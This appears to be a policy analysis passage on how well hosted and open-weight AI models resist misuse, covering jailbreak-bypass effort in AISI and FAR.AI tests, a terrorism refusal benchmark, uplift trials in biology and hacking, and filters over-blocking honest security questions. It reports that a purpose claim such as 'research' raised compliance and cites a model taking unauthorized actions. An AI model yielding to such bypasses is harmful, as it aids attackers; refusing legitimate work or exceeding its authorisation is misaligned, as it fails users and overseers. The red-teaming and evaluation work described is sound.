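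Biology is also one of the best-defended subjects. AISI often found bypasses much more easily in other subjects, partly because some monitoring systems cover only one kind of misuse. Some models answered certain harmful requests without any bypass. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public contest, differences in general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

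Getting past the safeguards of open-weight models took far less time than getting past those of well-defended hosted models, but about as long as for hosted models with weaker protection. This comparison is central to the dispute over publishing weights. Hosting lets a provider protect a model, but some providers do little to protect theirs. Kimi K3's safeguards, for example, did not stop it from attempting to develop software attacks even while Moonshot was still hosting it.

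OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the model's safeguards as the company's strongest so far. The Decoder reported that AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal bypass of the protections against cyber misuse. The bypass worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including long tasks with many steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version held. The drop from seven hours in the earlier test doesn't show that safeguards have weakened, because that test concerned biology rather than hacking.

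In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four hosted models and estimated what an attacker using its software would spend to find a universal bypass. It defined a universal bypass as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding one cost under $300 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

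That is good evidence of a large gap between providers, but $14,000 is not the price of defeating the stronger two. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, held back some of its own attacks, and found that expertise could increase successful bypasses about tenfold for some models. Human experts bypassed GPT-5.6's safeguards before its launch. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal cyber bypasses in every round of testing, some within hours, and that OpenAI then blocked the specific ones it learned of.

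Another widely quoted figure comes from Bengio and colleagues, who reported in November 2025 that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. The figure rests on developers' own reports about prompt injection, attacks that use specially written input to make a model ignore its safeguards, so it doesn't measure every kind of misuse. It also covers ten tries, so the success rate for a single try is lower. If tries were independent, a 6.7% success rate per try would produce at least one success in ten tries half the time. At the same rate, at least one of 50 tries would succeed 97% of the time, so it matters how many tries a provider allows.

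| Who tested | Hosted model | Kind of misuse | Effort to find a universal bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Unnamed, the earlier of two | Biology | 10 minutes of expert time |
| AISI | Unnamed, released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours of expert time |
| AISI, as The Decoder reports | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| AISI, as Penligent reports | GPT-5.6, before launch | Hacking | Hours, in some rounds |
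| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Weapons and hacking | Under $300 each |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Weapons and hacking | None found; estimated above $14,000 |

If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, six hours costs $1,200, the same amount Anthropic thinks an experienced team would spend on computing to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3. The first success against a well-defended hosted model may therefore cost an attacker no more than removing the refusals from a large open-weight one. But a bypass, unlike a modified copy of an open-weight model, works only until the provider notices and fixes it. The protection hosting offers depends heavily on how fast the provider reacts, which none of these tests measured.

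### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Most of these tests measured how hard an expert must work to bypass a model's safeguards, but Tech Against Terrorism tested how models respond to someone who makes no effort to bypass them. In the July 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, it put single written questions to 27 models, with no follow-up or second attempt after a refusal, and graded nearly 2,500 answers.

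The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it. In about a third of all answers, the models gave more help with building weapons or preparing mass killings than a user could have found with a search engine.

Each request came in several versions that differed only in the stated purpose. The models complied 17% of the time when the user declared a harmful aim and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. Tech Against Terrorism sees this as a structural weakness, because the provider usually can't check users' claims about themselves. It is a weakness, but some of the difference may be appropriate, because researchers do ask about terrorism. A model that ignored every stated purpose would have to either refuse them or help people who say they want to kill. The result is most worrying for requests that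 a provider should refuse regardless of who asks.

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two thirds of those about less obviously violent work, such as keeping an operation secret. The pilot included two models with their safeguards removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The overall refusal rate of 57% appears to include these two. If it does, and each model was asked the same number of questions, the rate without them would be about 61%.

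Only four of the 27 models were closed, too few to show how much protection hosting gives. The two safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that the main difference in safety was not between open and closed models, but that finding applies to models as their developers released them. Anyone can remove Falcon3's refusals, and the pilot's two models with refusals removed show how much safety might remain.

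The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has catalogued, so its averages could change a good deal with a fuller sample. Tech Against Terrorism also campaigns for this kind of testing, which gives it an interest in alarming results, though it was open about the pilot's limits.

Tests that use single questions probably make the models look safer than they are. Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 hosted models with both single questions and longer conversations. Depending on the model, 2% to 65% of the single questions succeeded, as did 8% to 88% of the conversations. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 3% and 25%. Conversations succeeded less often than single questions against three Amazon models, so no fixed factor can reliably convert single-question results into conversation results. Cisco also found that one choice about how to run a model was associated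 with a 45-point drop in the success rate of longer conversations. Two companies that sell the same model may therefore give their customers very different protection without the customers knowing.

### Weaknesses outside the model

An attacker doesn't have to defeat the safeguards if he can use the access of someone the provider trusts. Companies connect their software to a hosted model with an access key, a kind of password. Anyone who steals a key appears to the provider to be the customer, as the French-speaking activist in Anthropic's cases did for a month. The provider can look for sudden changes in how a customer uses the model, but an account that serves thousands of people has no single pattern to compare against.

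False identities also weaken bans. A ban ends one account, so its value depends on how hard it is to open another. If that takes only an email address and five minutes, a banned user loses very little. Checking identity documents makes it harder, though criminals who already trade in stolen identities may be able to pass the check. In the grant-writing case that Anthropic uncovered, the banned operator was back within days.

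Paid customisation can weaken the model itself. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used a provider's customisation service to undo the safety training of its commercial hosted model for a few dollars. AISI also lists customisation as a form of access that can create vulnerabilities that are hard to fix. The provider can still screen customers' training examples and keep its filters running, but it loses most of this protection if it agrees to turn the filters off for these customers.

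### Restricted access and paused releases

Developers of the strongest cyber models have started to rely less on judging each request and more on choosing their users. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that the model lacks the safety filters built into Fable 5, its public counterpart. The Next Web reported that Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, blocks high-risk requests in computer security, biology and chemistry.

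This arrangement depends heavily on Fable 5's filters. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too great a cyber risk for the public. If users could easily bypass the filters, the public would in effect have the model Anthropic decided to withhold. FAR.AI's test the following month suggested that the filters were not easy to bypass, at least with the attacks it tried.

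Invited users face fewer filters than the public, so preventing misuse depends mostly on checking their identity. Someone who stole a partner's account could ask Mythos 5 for things that Fable 5 would block. But a provider can monitor a small group of known organisations much more closely than millions of strangers, and it knows whom to contact about suspicious activity.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, and in June it limited its new models to trusted partners at the US government's request. CNBC's July report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) says the White House also set up a programme called Gold Eagle, in which government and companies look for and fix software flaws. According to an unnamed source, the White House would use Gold Eagle to decide which companies could have new models. A White House official denied that the government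 approves releases and said that companies alone make these decisions. In September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic release models to selected partners first.

In November Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). In the same essay, he announced a separate delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training the company's next model, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

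Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that one company's responsible practices can push others to adopt them, so the announcement served a purpose beyond caution. But it came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when investors presumably didn't want products delayed, which makes the admission about the filters more credible. Anthropic's safeguards had just done as well as any in FAR.AI's comparison, so if they aren't good enough for the next models, providers with much weaker safeguards have even less reason to think theirs are.

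### What honest users lose

Strict filters can block legitimate work. Fable 5's filters are meant to allow secure programming, fixing flaws, analyzing malware and security training. But SecurityBrief UK reports that they have a wider safety margin than those of earlier models and can block a harmless request that isn't clearly safe.

Even a fairly accurate filter can block far more honest requests than malicious ones, because most requests are honest. Suppose users send a million security questions, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the others will stop 950 malicious questions and 19,980 honest ones, or about 21 honest questions for every malicious one. Cutting the share of honest questions blocked to 0.2% would reduce this to about two, but the provider may only be able to do so by letting more malicious questions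 through.

The problem is worst where honest and harmful requests look alike. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that no filter can separate offensive from defensive programming finely enough. In his view, Anthropic could close the gaps only by allowing the similar requests too, or by broadly removing Fable's ability to write code. This may be too pessimistic about monitoring, which can draw on a user's whole history, but it fairly describes the difficulty of filtering a single request. Filters work better in subjects with fewer legitimate uses, which AISI gives as one reason providers have been able to build stronger safeguards against biological misuse.

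Providers can limit the damage from bypasses by responding in proportion to the danger. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates the severity of cyber bypasses from 0 to 4, based partly on how much ability a bypass unlocks. A provider could use such a scale to justify a quick, blunt filter against a severe bypass, and to tolerate a minor one until it has a more precise fix. Without a scale, the press may use "jailbreak" for both a trick that produces a rude poem and one that produces a working attack.

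Vetting spares approved users most of these refusals, but the burden then falls on people who never get approval. Attackers benefit whenever a programme leaves out a defender. Someone has to decide which hospitals or software projects are important enough to approve, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no company to vouch for her. If the government takes over these decisions, as CNBC's source expects, approval for foreign defenders may also depend on its relations with their countries.

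### Measuring what hosting adds

Existing tests compare different models, so they can't separate the effect of hosting from the effect of each developer's skill. A direct test would give one group of testers the weights of a capable model and another group the same model as a hosted service, with filters, monitoring, bans and identity checks all working. Both groups would include novices and experts, and would have the same time and money to complete the same harmless stand-in tasks.

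The provider would have to ban members of the hosted group whenever it noticed them, so that they had to start again. Testers who work with a provider probably don't lose their accounts when they trigger an alarm, so the published hours may leave out much of what slows a criminal down. The organisers would record how many tasks each group completed, how soon the provider noticed, and how long a bypass kept working after its first use. They would also send the service many ordinary requests from biologists and security staff and count how many it refused.

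If novices with the weights finished most tasks in a day, while novices using the hosted service finished hardly any in a month, hosting would clearly protect against the largest group of potential attackers. Experts might still succeed with either kind of access. The case for withholding weights would then depend on whether the provider caught the experts using its service before they finished, since an expert who goes unnoticed for a month has most of what the weights would have given him.

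Providers could publish some of this evidence now from their own records, including the median time between the first use of a bypass and its fix, the share of banned users who returned, and how often human reviewers overturned refusals. A count of closed accounts can't replace these figures, because it rises both when detection improves and when misuse grows.

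## How much a model adds to what a malicious user could already do

Breaking a model's safeguards is useful to a criminal only if the model can then help him do something he couldn't do before. In 2025 and 2026, several teams ran controlled studies of this added ability, called uplift. The models helped beginners a great deal with written biology problems, but had no clear effect on whether they could finish a demanding series of laboratory tasks.

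### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or more persistent. Both groups get the internet because nearly every real attacker has it.

How much a model appears to add depends heavily on the task used to test it. Researchers can repeat a quiz on every new model without recruiting anyone, but a model that can answer an expert's question may be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. Asking participants to write a plan shows whether they can get usable advice out of the model, though a plan can look sound on paper and fail in practice. Laboratory work comes closest to what an attacker would have to do, but it takes months. The study may also fail to detect a difference between participants with and without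 the model if too many in both groups fail for ordinary reasons.

How researchers express a result can also mislead readers. AISI found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment, compared with people using only the internet. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been one to four. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

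### Novices in biology

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those in the AI group could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without it. Experts scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

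The study was only partly randomised. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, while the other 47 typically did a single task under one condition. The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so a novice who copied the model's answer would often have done better. Zhang and colleagues also stress that 89.6% of the AI users gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure could overstate how easily they did so, since some people may have met refusals and not mentioned them.

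The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave a very different result. It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They worked in a laboratory without a teacher for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on harmless tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks.

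Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they combined the results of all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times.

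People with AI did get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI reached the stage than of people without it. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that partial progress into success, but the trial was too short to tell.

The result surprised the people who study this risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), to predict the result. The median guess was 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group. The virologists overestimated the most, with medians of 40% and 30%.

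AISI's laboratory studies look less reassuring. AISI says that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues could check for this link in only one task, and they didn't find it. AISI's finding is weaker evidence than the published trial, because its report gave no numbers for these studies and motivated participants may both use a model more and work harder.

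### Newer models and trained users

Both published studies used models from mid-2025, so they provide little evidence of what a novice could do with models from late 2026. Since then, Anthropic has released Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1, and OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 and Astra. Open-weight models trail hosted ones by only months, so the best of them are probably also more capable than the models used in the laboratory trial.

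Slow trials are also a problem in medicine, where *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial's publication. Quizzes keep up better with new models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 48.3% to 61% for 13 models on a July 2026 version of a test about human pathogens, against 31% for human experts. But models already beat experts on such tests before the laboratory trial began, and novices in that trial gained little from using them.

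Anthropic now treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use biological or chemical weapons that could cause a catastrophe. R&D World reports that it put Fable 5.1 in the same category. This is mainly a precaution, since the company says it can't be fully confident either way. In one exercise, five teams of three used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

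Trained people may gain more than novices do. Anthropic had six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease beat all three pairs that had one. Graders guessed that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the pairs did it in 16 hours. Six pairs are too few to settle anything, and no pair worked without the model for comparison. But if a model lets general biologists match specialists, more people who already know how to work in a laboratory could attempt something dangerous.

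### Whether the information is already online

Uplift studies compare people who have access to AI with people who have a search engine but no AI. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the group with AI was more than three times as accurate as the comparison group. This is evidence against an argument sceptics often make, that anyone determined enough could find the same information with a search engine because models learn mostly from public text.

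One of their results does support the sceptics. When the researchers gave every participant the paper on which a long virology problem was based, novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, which the researchers treat as no real difference. The comparison is flawed because the models didn't receive the paper and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. But it suggests that much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding and recognising the right source. The paper is online among thousands of others that look equally relevant to someone who has never studied the subject.

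Tech Against Terrorism instead compared models' answers with the results of automated web searches like those a competent person might run. In CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, Adam Hadley reports that 15 of 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the searches found. Nine gave accurate operational detail. One such answer was enough to count a model, so the figures show that the problem is widespread but not how often a user would encounter it. The automated searches are also a poor measure of what a patient person could find with access to a library.

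### Skill, materials and intent

An attacker needs more than information. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of producing a sound plan and a 1 in 50 chance of carrying it out, so his overall chance of success is 1 in 500. A model that guaranteed a sound plan would raise this tenfold, to 1 in 50. To raise it further, the model would also have to help with the practical work.

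Biologists have long argued that the practical work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing. The laboratory trial partly supports this, because both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But 55% of the people with only the internet learned to grow human cells, a skill that the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. In a task that required exact analysis of genetic sequences, the problem was errors by the models rather than users' lack of manual skill, and developers are likely to fix this weakness. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, predicts that attempts will fail where AI, people and equipment interact, and identifies a possible point of control there.

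The trial's organisers also supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious capability.

The forecasters seem to give these other obstacles a lot of weight. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success therefore roughly doubled their estimate of the risk. These are opinions from a group that had just misjudged the trial itself, but there seems to be no better estimate of how laboratory success affects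 the risk of an outbreak.

### Hacking by beginners and experts

In 2025, advice from a model mostly did not translate into results in computer attacks, although it should do so more easily there than in attacks that need a laboratory and materials. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial for AISI at the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks, half of them with models such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and the differences in completion were generally too small to rule out chance.

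On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave novices basic skills, or enough encouragement to continue. If so, AI may mainly increase the number of beginners who become attackers. Half of the AI users also had requests refused, which would not have happened with a model whose safeguards had been removed.

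AI users who finished a challenge were also faster than those without AI, 2.2 times as fast among novices and 1.4 times as fast among people with technical skills, although these differences could also be due to chance. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a hacking competition where 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. AI raised output by up to 4.1 times among elite teams and did less for unskilled ones. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that, in the same contest, the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. These accounts can both be true, because AI may mainly help weak teams solve challenges they otherwise couldn't and help strong teams get through more of them. Teams chose whether to use AI, so neither result cleanly measures how much it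 helped.

Defenders face more attackers if a model helps beginners, whereas if it speeds up experts, each expert can attack more targets. Many of the cases Anthropic has recorded are of the second kind, with capable groups using a model to save labour.

RAND's trial was soon out of date. Four weeks after it appeared, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with human participants and concluded that the AI of April 2026 made hacking ability much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. An agent does the work itself instead of advising a person, so the user's lack of skill matters much less. Most people have no equivalent yet in biology, because someone still has to do the lab work by hand.

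### Whether terrorists would use it

In the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin accept that AI makes propaganda, translation and research on targets faster and cheaper for terrorists, but they find little evidence that it gives them abilities they lacked before. Terrorists mostly innovate by finding new uses for ordinary things. Attackers were using knives and vehicles while politicians were warning about weapons of mass destruction and digital catastrophe. President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks in 2009, but Glazzard and colleagues know of no destructive cyberattack since then that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation.

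They also doubt that easily produced propaganda will recruit many people. Everyone else can produce more content too, so attention becomes harder to get, and a movement that prizes religious authority may lose respect if its followers learn that a machine wrote its sermons. Exaggerating the threat also diverts money and attention to imagined attacks from more likely ones.

Hadley replied that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer is the kind of cheap, simple and hard-to-detect tool that terrorists favour. It also avoids one drawback that Glazzard and colleagues mention, that using AI may leave evidence for the police. Hadley is more concerned about individuals who radicalise themselves online and might find encouragement in a model's answers than about terrorist organisations, which he thinks adopt new technology as slowly as everyone else.

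Hadley's reply is persuasive about adoption, but he doesn't show how much a stripped model would add to what terrorists can already do. A tool can be cheap, simple and hard to detect, as a map is, without adding much. His description also fits small models much better than large ones, since running one of the largest privately costs tens of thousands of pounds a month. The models closest to his ideal terrorist tool are therefore the ones terrorists could learn least from, unless a hosting company offers the large ones without safeguards. The sceptics rely heavily on what terrorists have done so far, but that record would look much the same whether or not a real change was about to happen.

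Others take a position in between. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An analysis from the Hudson Institute finds that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but the likely ones only moderately so, and warns that small gains in efficiency can compound. Hadley thinks encouragement is the effect that matters most for individuals, but nobody has run a controlled study of it, and an ethical one is hard to imagine.

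### Small gains for many or large gains for a few

Whether a small gain for many people matters more than a large gain for a few depends on how many people try, how likely they were to succeed without the model, and how much harm each success does. The expected added harm is the number of people who try, times the increase in their chance of success, times the harm per success. The numbers in this table are invented.

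| Who tries | Number | Chance of success without the model | With the model | Harm per success | Added expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by beginners | 100,000 | 10% | 11% | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Fraud by skilled gangs | 20 | 30% | 60% | $500,000 | $3 million |
| Biological attack by novices | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 3 in a million | $50 billion | $100 million |
| Biological attack by trained teams | 5 | 1% | 2% | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |

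In fraud, raising many beginners' success rate by one percentage point does more damage than doubling the professionals' rate. In biology, by contrast, trained teams account for 25 times as much added harm as novices, even though the model triples the novices' chance of success and only doubles the teams'. This is because the teams already had a realistic chance of succeeding without the model.

The result depends heavily on that starting point. If the novices' chance were 1 in 10,000 and the model tripled it, the added harm from novices would be $10 billion, four times that from the teams. It was therefore useful that the laboratory trial measured how well novices do without AI, which experts had disputed, even though the trial's tasks fall far short of an attack.

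AI can also change the number of people who try. If it drew another 100,000 beginners into fraud, as RAND's finding about early encouragement suggests it might, successful frauds would rise from 10,000 to 22,000, and the added harm would be $120 million rather than $10 million. A trial with a fixed list of participants can't detect this effect, because everyone in it has already agreed to try.

### A trial that could settle the matter

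For a decision about publishing a model's weights, the right comparison is with the best open-weight model already available, rather than with ordinary internet access, because people can already download capable models. A better trial would have three groups: one with the internet alone, one with that open-weight model, and one with the new model after its refusals had been removed. Each group would include novices and trained biologists. They would spend several months on a complete but harmless project, including ordering the materials, and the organisers would teach the AI users how to get the most out of a model.

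A trial would need about 430 people in each group, or roughly 1,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a research organisation whose staff helped run it. At the same cost per person, the larger trial would cost about $16 million, though it could be cheaper because many costs are fixed. That is a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. METR considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, since the first trial took four people more than a year.

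METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests for each new model. The author concedes that this works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A developer that publishes weights can't do that after release, so it would need the result beforehand, but delaying the release by a year would leave it with an outdated model.

The ethical difficulties are harder to solve with money. Participants learn more about making a weapon as the tasks get closer to the real thing, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes and argue about how well these represent it. Trained biologists are the most informative participants but also the most dangerous to train further. Researchers can't recruit people who intend to kill, and paid students may give up sooner than a fanatic would, or learn faster. Would-be attackers could also learn from a clear positive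 result which model to use. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weigh the risks of publishing before they released their findings, which were mostly reassuring. If a trial found a large uplift from a model whose weights were already public, a board would have to decide whether to warn defenders, knowing that the warning would inform everyone else too.
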